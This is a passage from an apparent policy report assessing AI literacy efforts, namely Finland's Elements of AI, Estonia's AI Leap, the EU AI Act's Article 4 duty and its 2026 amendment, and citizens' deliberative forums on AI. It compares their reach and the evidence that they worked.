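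Students can instead test a decision against each account. Suppose a county has $3 million to retrain office workers over three years. Spending it all now on one bookkeeping program would turn out badly if AI takes over bookkeeping in 2027. If the county waits for certainty, workers who need help this year get none. It could start with short courses, review them every six months and keep some money in reserve for sudden layoffs. *Quickly, There's No Time* applies the same standard to plans for superintelligence, judging a plan bad if it assumes there is plenty of time or has no fallback in case 2027 passes without the expected events.

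## National courses, school programmes and the EU's AI literacy duty

Nearly everyone goes to school and many people get training at work, so national programmes can reach people who would never choose to learn about AI's future. Most programmes so far teach people to understand and use existing AI, and their organisers have published far more about enrolment than about what participants learned.

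### Finland's Elements of AI

In spring 2018 the University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor launched Elements of AI, a free online course on AI's concepts, uses and limitations for people with no programming experience. The course takes about 30 hours, according to the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics*. The Elements of AI website says its creators wanted people to feel "empowered, not threatened" by AI.

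The original syllabus has six chapters, on what counts as AI, problem solving, probability, machine learning, neural networks and the implications for society. Much of it has aged well. The probability chapter, for example, teaches how to update odds as evidence comes in and how a spam filter combines evidence from many words.

The last chapter, as written in 2018, begins with the difficulty of predicting the future and usefully tells learners that past predictions about AI were often wrong. But it also says that superintelligence will not emerge from the narrow AI methods of the time, and treats killer-robot stories as a distraction from real problems. Many researchers would still agree, but the chapter doesn't mention that others disagree. The course also came out before METR measured time horizons, so its learners had no comparable figure for the speed of progress.

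About 90,000 people had registered for Elements of AI by September 2018, well above the original goal of 1% of Finns (FCAI, *Elements of AI becomes the most popular course at University of Helsinki*). During its presidency of the EU Council in 2019, Finland offered the course to all Europeans, and the European Commission translated it into the EU's official languages (Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans*). The new goal was 1% of Europeans, or about 4.5 million people. By July 2026, just over 2 million people from more than 170 countries had registered (Aschemann, *Open Online Course Elements of AI*). About 40% were women and a quarter were over 45, an unusually broad audience for a computing course.

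Far fewer people finish the course than enrol. In 2021 The Nomad Today gave the completion rate as 15.9%. If that rate still holds, about 320,000 of the 2 million have completed the course. In the same article, the university's rector said that about 2% of Finns had completed it, or roughly 110,000 people. For that many to finish at a 15.9% completion rate, one Finn in eight would have had to enrol. Either Finns finished much more often than other people or the 2% includes some who only enrolled.

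Someone who stops after three chapters may have learned all she wanted. But the course covers the future last, so most people who register probably never reach that part.

To pass, learners have to do 90% of the exercises and get at least half of them right. Passing shows that they could answer questions soon after reading the material, but not how much they already knew or what they remember a year later. An employer could find out by giving the course to a randomly chosen half of its staff first, then testing everyone just before the other half begins.

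### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonian President Alar Karis announced AI Leap (TI-Hüpe) in February 2025. The programme is named after Tiger Leap, which put computers into the country's schools in the 1990s. According to Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), the plan was to give about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers access to AI learning applications on 1 September 2025.

Estonian teachers got access to the AI applications on time, but students had to wait until late January 2026, almost five months longer than planned. Schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons until an amendment passed in December, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study written with AI assistance. The delay happened even though Estonia is small and very digital and its president backed the project.

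The pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools and cost €4 million, split evenly between the education ministry and private partners such as the telecoms company Telia. Teachers received premium versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, along with training and groups for comparing lessons. Students received ITI, an application based on ChatGPT that OpenAI and University of Tartu researchers jointly developed. A student who asks ITI for an essay on Greek gods first gets questions about what the essay is for and whether they are short of time. Its developers check it against 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as whether it prompts students to explain their reasoning.

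About 12,500 students opened an account in the first year, and between 4,000 and 5,700 used it each month in the spring, or between a fifth and just over a quarter of those eligible (Visak, in *Enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru*). Students gave it an average rating of 3.07 out of 5. Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, says the most common complaint was that ITI asks too many questions. In ERR News' *Students say our model is annoying but full of potential*, he reports that students find it "really annoying".

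Jaan Aru, who leads the programme's impact study, says in Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* that students learn more from a tool that guides them step by step but don't necessarily prefer it. Popularity is therefore a poor measure of learning, and a low rating may not mean that an application teaches badly. But students can't learn from an application they have abandoned for one that gives them the answer.

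Teachers' use of AI rose sharply. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) reports that 95% of nearly 800 teachers in the programme surveyed in spring had used AI in their work, whereas 47% of teachers in an earlier survey had never done so. The increase can't all be attributed to AI Leap, because teachers elsewhere were also taking up AI, and teachers who used it may have been more willing to answer the survey.

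The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomised trial of how ITI affects learning, using standardised tests and students' chat logs. Apolitical's case study says the findings are due in late 2026. That is too late to affect the decision to expand, because Estonia announced before the pilot that vocational schools and new tenth-graders would join in September 2026. Visak said in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) that he knew of no vocational school that had not asked to take part.

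### What Estonian students wanted to discuss

The trial was not designed to measure whether students understand where AI is going. Mihkel Mariusz Jezierski, who runs the student programme, told Kuulutaja that the programme had at first treated AI literacy mainly as using applications and giving them suitable tasks.

From March to May 2026, 950 students in 18 schools discussed AI's effects on learning, relationships, creativity and their sense of the future (Jezierski, in *Students expect clear rules for using AI*). They wondered where they would fit into future work, and whether their creativity would matter if AI seemed to do many things better. AI Leap now aims to cover AI's effects on society, the environment and democracy. That would be a clear improvement, but a class could study all three topics and still not learn how fast AI is improving or why forecasts differ.

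Some of the programme's public messages contain forecasts. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Leap Estonia* says the programme counters stereotypes by promoting the idea that AI will not replace jobs. AI Leap's initiator, Linnar Viik, says on the programme's website that people who are better at using AI, rather than AI itself, will take future jobs. According to the e-Governance Academy, when students worried that learning to program had become pointless, Visak told them that the field was changing, not disappearing, and needed more data scientists and security specialists.

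Visak may well be right, and his answer is kinder than telling a 17-year-old to give up. But a student who starts a computing degree in 2027 will look for her first job around 2030, by which time some forecasters expect AI to have fully automated coding. She could hear about that forecast as well as the reasons others expect companies to keep hiring engineers. Calling one side a stereotype makes it harder for her to ask about it.

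### China and the United States

China has gone further in making lessons compulsory. Since September 2025, the city of Beijing has required primary and secondary schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year, either as a separate subject or within science and computing. Other places set their own hours, and Hangzhou chose ten, though news reports often describe Beijing's rule as national. The education ministry's national guidelines of May 2025 instead set out stages in which young children try AI out, lower secondary students learn how it works, and older students design projects and consider its effects on society. The ministry also told schools not to let primary pupils use open-ended AI text generators on their own.

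Eight hours a year over 12 years of school comes to 96 hours, more than three times the length of Elements of AI. Repeating the lessons each year could help, because a pupil who tried the same task with a current AI system every September would see for herself how AI had changed by the time she left school. However, the national stages describe progress in the pupil's skills and don't include learning about how fast AI is progressing.

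US President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* on 23 April 2025. It set up a White House task force and a national student competition, prioritised AI training for teachers in existing grants, and told agencies to seek partnerships with companies and others to produce online teaching materials. The order's stated goals are AI literacy, an "AI-ready workforce" and future American innovators. It contains no syllabus, and federal law stops the government from dictating what schools teach. Whether American students learn anything about where AI is heading therefore depends on their state, their school and whoever wrote the materials.

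### The Commission and OECD framework

On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a framework that schools anywhere can use to plan AI lessons. Rowe (2026) says in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that the two organisations had support from international experts and CodeAI, the education nonprofit formerly called Code.org.

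The 2025 draft had 22 competences in four areas. MDIA, Malta's digital authority, lists the areas as engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. The final version has 19 competences, and the last area has changed from designing AI to shaping it (Digital Watch's *EU and OECD launch AI literacy framework for schools*). "Shaping" suggests a larger role for people who will never build an AI system but can influence how others use it.

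Several of the draft's competences help students cope with change. Students learn to decide whether a task suits AI, whether to accept, revise or reject its output, and how to test a system against criteria they have chosen. The draft also covers how AI is changing work and encourages students to be adaptable. But none of the 22 competences involves reading a trend, comparing forecasts or explaining why experts disagree. The OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* describes similar aims for the final version: understanding how AI works, evaluating its output, using it ethically and creatively, and making informed decisions about its opportunities and risks.

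A teacher could show students how AI is changing over time without waiting for a new framework. For example, when students test an AI system against their own criteria, the teacher could have them repeat the test on an older model.

Schools may pay more attention to the framework because it contributes to PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. In 2029 PISA will assess media and AI literacy for the first time (KI-Campus, *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission*, 2026). Countries that score badly often come under pressure to change what they teach.

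The long preparation limits what the test can cover. Between the framework's publication and the spring of 2029, METR's time horizon would grow about 26-fold if it doubled every seven months and about 300-fold if it doubled every four. Any question that relies on AI being unable to do something could be wrong by the time students answer it. Questions about reasoning would stay valid longer. For example, students could read two forecasts that define AGI differently and explain why the dates are 20 years apart, and the answer would still be right even if both forecasts turned out wrong.

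### The EU's duty on employers

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU's AI Act concerns adults at work. It binds providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use AI under their own authority, such as a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot. The definitions, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, exclude personal use, such as planning a holiday.

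The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). The table compares the original Article 4, as DATUREX reproduces it, with the new text in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| | Original text | Text since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What organisations must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
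| Level each person must reach | "Sufficient", with no definition | Organisations need not guarantee any specific level |
| The Commission and governments | No duty in this article | Must support organisations, and the Commission must publish practical examples |
| The European AI Board | No duty in this article | Must adopt recommendations, including common objectives |

Both versions cover staff and other people who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf, such as contractors. Under both, the organisation must also consider what these people already know, where they will use the AI and whom it will affect.

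The new law's preamble says that strict duties didn't suit every organisation and were a burden on small firms in particular. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would have replaced the mandatory duty altogether, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final text keeps a binding duty but makes it easier to meet, since a firm that offers a decent course has probably complied even if some of its staff learn nothing.

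National market surveillance authorities, which check products for safety, enforce Article 4. The original duty applied from February 2025, but the authorities could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers that predates the amendment. The weaker duty replaced the original six days before that date.

Cabral (2025) points out that the AI Act sets no fine for breaching Article 4. The Commission said that authorities could impose penalties under national laws, so the consequences may differ from country to country. Someone harmed by an untrained employee's use of AI might also sue under national law. Germany's regulator advises organisations to keep records of their training, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care (Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*). Such records show that staff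 attended training, but the Commission said even before the amendment that nobody had to measure what staff knew.

The Commission's minimum content was what AI is, how it works, which systems the organisation uses, and their opportunities and dangers. For example, staff who write advertisements with ChatGPT should know that it can produce made-up information. The German regulator adds that organisations should take account of the latest developments and offer refresher training. That treats change as a reason to update the course rather than as something to teach. An employee could learn about new features every year without learning how much AI had improved over five years or how it might affect her job.

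The Act's definition of AI literacy also includes people affected by AI, but Article 4 does not require employers to teach them. For example, a bank has to support training for clerks who use AI to assess loans, but not for the applicants they reject.

### Whether knowing more changes how people feel about AI

Tests of people's knowledge suggest that understanding AI may make them less comfortable with it, although many of the people who run AI courses hope for the opposite. For *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel compared countries and ran six further studies. They found that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it.

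People who knew less about AI were more likely to find it magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. They did not think it was more capable or more ethical. Someone who knows that a language model predicts patterns in text may still admire the poem but be less amazed by it. For tasks that people don't see as especially human, such as analysing test results, this difference disappeared or reversed.

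In the Swedish survey, by contrast, people who rated their own knowledge highly were more optimistic. The two results are compatible because feeling informed about AI is different from scoring well on a test about it. The studies also measured different attitudes, and someone might be happy to let AI write a birthday poem but still expect it to damage democracy.

Tully and colleagues' main results compare people who already knew more about AI with people who knew less, so they don't show what a course would do. Knowledgeable people may differ in other ways; for example, they may have had more chances to see AI fail. The best evidence from a randomised experiment suggests the opposite effect, because British adults who used ChatGPT for half an hour came to think better of AI. A course with a lot of practice might therefore make people like AI more, while one that explains how it works might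 make it seem less wonderful.

A teacher couldn't judge from either effect whether her course had worked. Visak told ERR News that some Estonian students had chosen not to use AI, and he welcomed this because they had thought about the choice. A student who rejects AI for good reasons may understand it better than one who uses it for everything.

### Skills that may soon lose value

The case for teaching practical skills now is strong. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using commercial AI for schoolwork before AI Leap, according to Apolitical's case study. The programme's founders feared that strong students would use it to get ahead while weaker ones would use it instead of thinking for themselves. Workers in the Danish survey named a need for training as one of the main obstacles to using ChatGPT.

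The objection is that the skills may not last. e-Estonia's *AI Leap 2025* quotes the programme's planners as seeing no reason to look more than three years ahead, because even three years is a long time in technology. For example, the carefully worded instructions that a 2023 model needed may make no difference to a current one.

The longer the training, the more it matters if the skills go out of date. If a 30-hour course saves an office worker half an hour a week, she needs 60 weeks to get her time back, so she loses time overall if new software makes her skills useless after a year. With a two-hour workshop that has the same benefit, she gets her time back in four weeks. Schools and employers could therefore teach particular tools in short, repeated sessions and keep longer courses for knowledge that lasts, such as probability, how models learn from data and how to check a claim.

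The AI Literacy Framework's *Shaping Future Success* makes a similar promise of "durable skills", but that promise depends on a forecast of which skills will last. Many courses now teach people to check AI's work, which is sensible while AI makes mistakes that a person can spot. If AI becomes a better accountant than the person checking it, she may no longer be able to find its errors. Today's practical training could be useful for decades, with updates, if the slowest forecasts are right. On the fastest forecasts, there may be no course that protects an office job for long, and workers would have more use for savings, unemployment insurance and a say in what governments do.

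Learning about AI's trajectory can prompt people to reassess their skills. A bookkeeper who knows that AI's abilities have been growing quickly, and that experts disagree about how long this will last, has a reason to check every six months whether her skills are still worth having. If she has learned only this year's software, she may not think to check until her employer raises the question.

### Companies that help to teach

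AI companies are involved in many of these programmes. OpenAI helped build Estonia's student application and is helping to evaluate it, and also supplies the country's teachers with ChatGPT. By the summer of 2025, more than 60 companies and organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed a White House pledge to provide US schools with money, technology or teaching materials.

In return, schools get a language model that Estonia could hardly have built itself for €4 million, on conditions that ordinary users don't get. OpenAI may not train its model on students' conversations, and the application has to recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the student to Estonian support services. Teenagers complain that ITI won't just give them the answer, which suggests it isn't designed to get them hooked. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has also carried out an independent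 risk analysis of the programme, including its technology partners (AI Leap).

None of this removes the conflict of interest. A company gains if a generation of students and teachers gets used to its product, even if every lesson is accurate. The evaluation is a more serious problem, because OpenAI has a commercial interest in a good result. The universities could reduce this problem by publishing their plan before looking at the data, keeping control of the analysis and releasing the results whatever they are.

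Companies that offer AI training can also mislead people about what training they need. The Elements of AI website, which now offers training to firms, says that under the AI Act "AI training is mandatory" for all staff who use tools such as ChatGPT. That was doubtful even under the old Article 4, since the Commission had said it didn't intend to require particular training courses. It is even less accurate under the new Article 4, which an employer might satisfy with written guidance and advice from a colleague.

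It's harder to predict how suppliers would slant a lesson on AI's future. They could play down job losses to reassure parents, or exaggerate AI's progress to impress investors and make schools afraid of falling behind. Suppliers are likely to be more reliable when explaining how their products work than when telling students how worried to be about them.

Schools can teach that part without a supplier, because METR's chart, the expert surveys and the rival scenarios are free to read, and a class can compare them without an AI subscription. A teacher would still need a few hours to prepare, and someone would have to update the figures before she taught the lesson again.

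## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls on AI

In a deliberation, a randomly selected group receives balanced briefings, can question experts and holds structured discussions, and the organisers want to know what the group concludes. This gives participants more say in what they learn about AI than a course, a scenario or a lecture does. Since 2023, companies, governments and universities have held deliberations on AI in at least a dozen countries, mostly about products that already existed.

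### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper on how language models influence people's views, describes the method. Organisers first poll a random, representative sample on a set of policies. They then give participants balanced educational materials and have them discuss the policies in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards, participants answer the original questions again. Fishkin and his colleagues have often found large shifts in average opinion, along with gains in knowledge. Political opponents can also move closer together, at least on complicated policies that haven't become symbols of identity.

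A citizens' assembly, or citizens' panel, usually meets for longer than a deliberative poll and writes its own conclusions, whereas poll participants rate proposals written by others. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out this restriction and notes that the poll shows what the public would think if it had time to consider the matter, which may differ from what it thinks now. A minister who follows the result is still accountable to voters who did not see the briefing.

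### A weekend on chatbots in four countries

On 28 and 29 October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Meta ran the forum with the Behavioural Insights Team and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

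The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, and a third said they were interested in taking part. It invited 3,974 of these people and kept another 1,502 as a control group, who were asked to answer both surveys without a briefing or discussion. About 39% of those invited took part, and 74% of the control group completed the second survey.

Participants were probably more curious about AI than other people in their countries, since about 60% had already used ChatGPT or something similar less than a year after its launch. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, but they go too far in describing the results as generalisable to the whole population.

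Software moderated the video discussions. It managed the queue of speakers, nudged quiet people to talk, intervened when someone was rude and helped each group write questions for the experts. The agenda had 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against, and participants rated them from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). To estimate what the weekend changed, Chang and colleagues used the control group:

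effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal would let chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling her. American participants' average rating of it fell from 5.11 to 4.15, but the control group's also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77, so the estimated effect of deliberation is a drop of about 0.6 points. In Germany, support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users fell by 0.69 among participants and 0.50 among controls, so most of that change would apparently have happened without the deliberation.

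Of the 36 proposals in this comparison, the effect was statistically significant for 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two per country. The forum clearly changed some opinions in Spain, but the American result is weak because, if the tests were independent, chance would produce four or more significant effects about one time in ten.

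The largest German effect is also less impressive than it looks. Support for chatbots that rely mainly on national organisations for information rose by one point relative to the control group. Participants started 0.7 points below the control group and finished 0.3 above it, but their own support rose by only half a point, while the control group's fell by half a point. Some of this may be both groups moving back towards an average after unusual first answers. The German groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, possibly because people who attend a weekend of discussion aren't like those who stay at home.

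### What participants learned

Participants also took a five-question quiz before and after the weekend, and the briefing contained all the answers. The table gives the share who answered correctly on each of three questions. A hallucination is a false answer that a chatbot presents as fact.

| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a hallucination is | 25% → 33% | 40% → 60% | 29% → 46% | 34% → 50% |
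| How chatbots work | 38% → 37% | 44% → 49% | 41% → 47% | 30% → 37% |
| What data language models train on | 23% → 27% | 28% → 41% | 13% → 21% | 20% → 24% |

After a weekend with experts on hand, fewer than half of the participants in each country could identify the correct description of how a chatbot works. The reported gains may also be slightly too high, because Chang and colleagues give quiz results only for participants, and people can do better on a quiz because they have seen it before.

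On questions with a single correct answer, the gains mostly coincided with a drop in "don't know" answers. Chang and colleagues infer that people were learning new things rather than giving up mistaken beliefs. If so, deliberation may be better at teaching unfamiliar terms than at correcting mistaken ideas, such as the belief that a language model copies the human brain.

A later forum, also organised by Meta with Stanford, had similar results. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that the share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI, the most advanced kind, rose from 51% to 79%. The share who answered correctly rose only from 40% to 47% on how AI models learn, and was almost unchanged on what data they use (12% before, 13% after). The lab concludes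 that deliberation clarified definitions but didn't necessarily improve understanding of how AI works. Neither forum's quiz included a question on how fast AI was improving.

### Questions about next year's products

The forums' topics have followed the industry's products. In October 2024 Meta and Stanford moved from chatbots to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user) and asked people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about them. One of the two main questions was how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). In November 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum on agents with 503 people in the United States and India. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were more willing to accept them for medical or financial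 tasks if the user had to approve the final step (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *People Shaping AI*).

The forum on AI glasses came closest to asking about the future. Participants rated three proposals about recording, then rated them again for a world ten years from now in which many people wear such glasses. The two sets of ratings hardly differed. After deliberation, 86% wanted the user to control when the glasses record today, and 83% wanted this in the ten-year scenario.

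This doesn't mean that people expect AI to stand still, because the future version of the question changed how many people wore the glasses but included no forecast of what AI might be able to do by 2035. Some participants made their own predictions. Many thought the technology would by then handle decisions about recording better, while others worried that wearers would lose the habit of thinking critically.

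People also tended to leave these forums thinking better of AI. In all nine countries, the share who said AI had a positive impact on their lives rose by 1 to 12 percentage points during the event. Among Americans, it rose from 50% to 54% in 2023 and, in a new sample, from 38% to 47% in 2025. By contrast, the audience for the Harvard lecture on extinction, who heard mainly one side, became more worried. Discussion does not inherently make people more or less favourable to AI, and a weekend about useful products will probably leave them more favourable than a weekend about its dangers.

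Percentages from these events can mislead. The share of Americans who wanted governments to decide how people use AI glasses in public rose from 32% to 39%, but the average rating barely moved, and most of the increase matches a fall in "don't know" answers. The lab's report on the glasses forum compares participants with the control group only before the event, so it can't separate the effect of deliberation from other changes during those weeks.

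### Smaller panels in Belgium, Britain and Switzerland

Belgium convened 60 residents to discuss AI over three weekends between February and April 2024, while it held the presidency of the EU Council. Agence Europe (2024) reports that the organisers sent 16,000 invitations and chose the 60 at random. The members heard speakers from universities and business, then wrote nine messages to Belgian and European leaders, which the Belgian presidency published in 2024 as *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*.

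They discussed much larger changes than the Stanford forums did. They asked how governments would fund social security if people did fewer jobs, and whether the present economic model could then last. They suggested that a tax on robots might help pay for training. They also wanted every profession to keep enough knowledge to take over if an AI system fails in a cyberattack or a power cut, which is a sensible precaution however fast AI advances.

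Their treatment of forecasts was thin. They wrote that AI would probably change the jobs of about 60% of workers and eliminate 7% of jobs, and credited the International Monetary Fund. They added that specialists had no accurate forecast yet, but did not say which experts disagreed, over what period or why.

The members recognised how little they had known. They described a big gap between what citizens know about AI's development and "the speed and scale of its rollout", and said decision makers were responsible for closing it. They wanted a large public information effort, but not so much material that people got lost in it.

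In Britain, a People's Panel on AI met for a week in November 2023, alongside the government's AI Safety Summit. Its members came from across England, questioned experts and attended public events around the summit. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI (Davies 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). Tim Davies, whose organisation Connected by Data ran the panel, later attended the launch of the Belgian results and found that many of the nine messages resembled the British findings (*Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*). This similarity makes it less likely that either panel's conclusions were peculiar to a few dozen people, although the panels met within six months of each other and probably heard similar arguments.

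A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland met in person for four full days in 2025, after a survey of residents. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with researchers at the University of Geneva. People in the region used AI heavily despite serious worries about cyberattacks, faked videos and privacy (EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*).

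In an October 2025 poll, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals from Colorado's AI act, which covers algorithms that help decide matters such as employment and housing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* notes that the act regulates predictive systems rather than generative ones like ChatGPT, so the poll did not test how people would plan for much more capable AI.

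### Writing a balanced briefing

In the Stanford forums, an advisory committee checks the briefing materials and supplies many of the experts. The reviewers for the six-company forum on agents included the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and academics from two Indian institutions, and some of them also answered participants' questions. In the glasses forum, 57% of participants put questions to an optional chatbot that drew only on the briefing. Anything the briefing leaves out is therefore missing from the chatbot's answers, and participants might not think to ask an expert about it.

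Briefings that list arguments for and against work well for a question such as whether smart glasses should require permission before recording, because people on both sides largely agree on what the glasses do. They work less well when experts disagree about what will happen. If a briefing gave half a page each to "AI will transform the economy by 2030" and "it won't", readers might assume that experts were evenly divided.

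The joint statement by AI 2027's authors and their critics suggests a better method. A committee could list what such opponents already agree on in the briefing. Each side could then write its own case, with a date and a definition for every forecast, and check the other side's case for factual errors. The briefing could also explain how well each policy would work if AI improved quickly and if it stalled.

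The committee would also have to work fast. Stanford published its full American report on the November 2025 glasses forum in June 2026, seven months later. At the doubling time that METR's latest measurements imply, AI's time horizon would almost quadruple in that period. A panel's views on principles, such as who should consent to a recording, will stay useful longer than its views on which tasks AI can be trusted with.

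### Letting people decide what to prepare for

The best argument for deliberation is that forecasts don't settle what a society should protect. Even if experts agreed that AI would soon halve hospital paperwork, someone would still have to decide whether nurses spent the time with patients, went home earlier or lost their jobs. Belgium's panel wanted hospitals to use the time for patients and warned against creating new pressure at work. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* bases the case on the right of people affected by a policy to have a say in its contents and to be able to understand the reasons for it. Panel members can ask why workers should bear the burden of retraining, while people who receive a leaflet about it can only follow or ignore the advice.

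That argument is weaker if a sponsor has already decided what is open to discussion. The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants could demand safeguards, but the questions presupposed that companies would build agents and people would use them.

Petit and Oleart (2026) make a similar complaint about Belgium's panel, which they observed, in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They argue that it built support for an existing EU policy of investing in AI, a policy that large technology companies had helped to shape, while appearing to give ordinary citizens a voice. The Belgian foreign ministry did choose the subject and organise the panel, and the members did call for European investment. But the members also warned that a few companies' power over AI could endanger democracy,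 and they questioned the economic model itself, which suggests that the panel did not merely serve big companies' interests.

Participants in Meta's forums also gave some answers that were unwelcome to the company. For example, opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Sponsors seem to influence the questions more than the answers, so an independent committee should write the questions as well as check the briefing.

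These events have a poor record of influencing policy so far. Belgium's panel met after negotiators had settled the EU's AI Act, and the panel's organisers acknowledged that the Act did not sufficiently address members' concerns about the environment and deepfakes (Press Club). *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the meetings, explains that members produced a vision rather than a list of recommendations, which makes it hard to check whether anyone followed it. Meta has described its forums as a complement to expert advice (*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, 2024), and its account of the 2025 forum on agents doesn't name a product that changed as a result. A sponsor could fix this with little effort by promising, before the event, to answer each proposal in public by a set date.

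Cost depends mainly on the format. Belgium's panel required 360 days of its members' time, plus travel, meeting rooms and facilitators working in two languages. Online forums are easier to enlarge, and Meta's 2023 event had nearly twice as many participants as planned. But even a cheap forum reaches few people directly. At a hypothetical €5,000 per member, giving 1% of Belgians the same experience as the panel would cost about €590 million. By comparison, Estonia's pilot year of AI in schools cost roughly €200 per eligible student.

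Deliberation can therefore prepare a country only if its results influence people who weren't there, and there is little evidence that they do. Four months after the British panel, Connected by Data (2024) reported that it was still having a "ripple effect" on policy discussions, but this was the organisers' own impression and concerned policy circles rather than the public. The Belgian members were surprised that their country's media took so little interest in them. Petit and Oleart quote the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." She argues that everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they never chose.

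People might still be more receptive to a panel's conclusions than to a ministry's. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, naming fellow workers as the source had at least as much effect as naming Oxford experts. A government could test this for a panel by sending a summary signed by the panel to some randomly chosen households and the same text signed by a minister to others, then asking both groups months later what they remembered and whether they believed it. Belgium's panel wanted to reach the public through AI training in community centres, youth organisations and retirement homes, where people already feel at home.

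## What the cases share, where they differ and what limits them

The table compares ten attempts to prepare the public for AI. They include lectures, lessons, courses and panels, and their organisers measured success in very different ways. A follow-up here means a second measurement at least a month after the first.

| What people received | Who, and for how long | Outcome and result | Control group | Follow-up |
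|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date for mass job losses (Menon and Zhang) | 2,440 Americans, one short text | Readers as a whole more concerned, but no more supportive of policies | Yes | None reported |
| A politician's speech on AI and jobs (Battiston and colleagues) | 11,418 people in three countries, one short text | Pessimistic speech raised demand for political action by 6.7 points | Yes | No difference found after about two months |
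| A lecture on extinction (Kestin and Soares) | 89 people at Harvard, one hour | Average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% | No | No |
| Office tasks with ChatGPT (Haslberger and colleagues) | 1,041 British adults, about half an hour | Better opinion of AI, more support for social policy | Yes | None reported |
| A video on AI and displaced workers (Merritt and colleagues) | American and British managers, two minutes | Intentions to adopt or promote AI fell by 0.4–0.5 standard deviations | Yes | None reported |
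| Help with doubling, applied to a virus (Lammers and colleagues) | American online workers, a few minutes | Estimates 173% higher, more support for distancing | Yes | None reported |
| The scenario *AI 2027* | Anyone who chose to read it | No measure of what readers learned | No | No |
| Elements of AI | Over 2 million registered, about 30 hours | About 16% finished, on 2021 figures | No | No |
| AI Leap | Estonian upper secondary students, one school year | Up to 5,700 monthly users, with results on learning due in late 2026 | Trial under way | Not yet |
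| A forum on chatbots (Chang and colleagues) | 1,545 people in four countries, one weekend | 8 to 20 points more could define a hallucination, and some policy ratings changed | For the ratings, not the quiz | None reported |

The shortest attempts have the best evidence. A researcher can randomly assign people to watch a two-minute video in an afternoon, but a ministry that has promised a programme to every school has no schools without it to use as a comparison. Researchers have therefore learned a fair amount from experiments about brief messages, but very little about sustained education.

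Few of the ten cases tested knowledge. The forum's quiz and the virus lesson had questions with right answers, but neither covered how fast AI was improving or why experts disagree about it. Concern was easier to change. The lecture made people more worried, while half an hour with ChatGPT made them less worried. People became more willing to say that politicians should do something, but less often changed their minds about a particular measure. The evidence is thinnest on whether people took action. Battiston and colleagues counted real signatures on petitions but couldn't tell which speech the signers had read.

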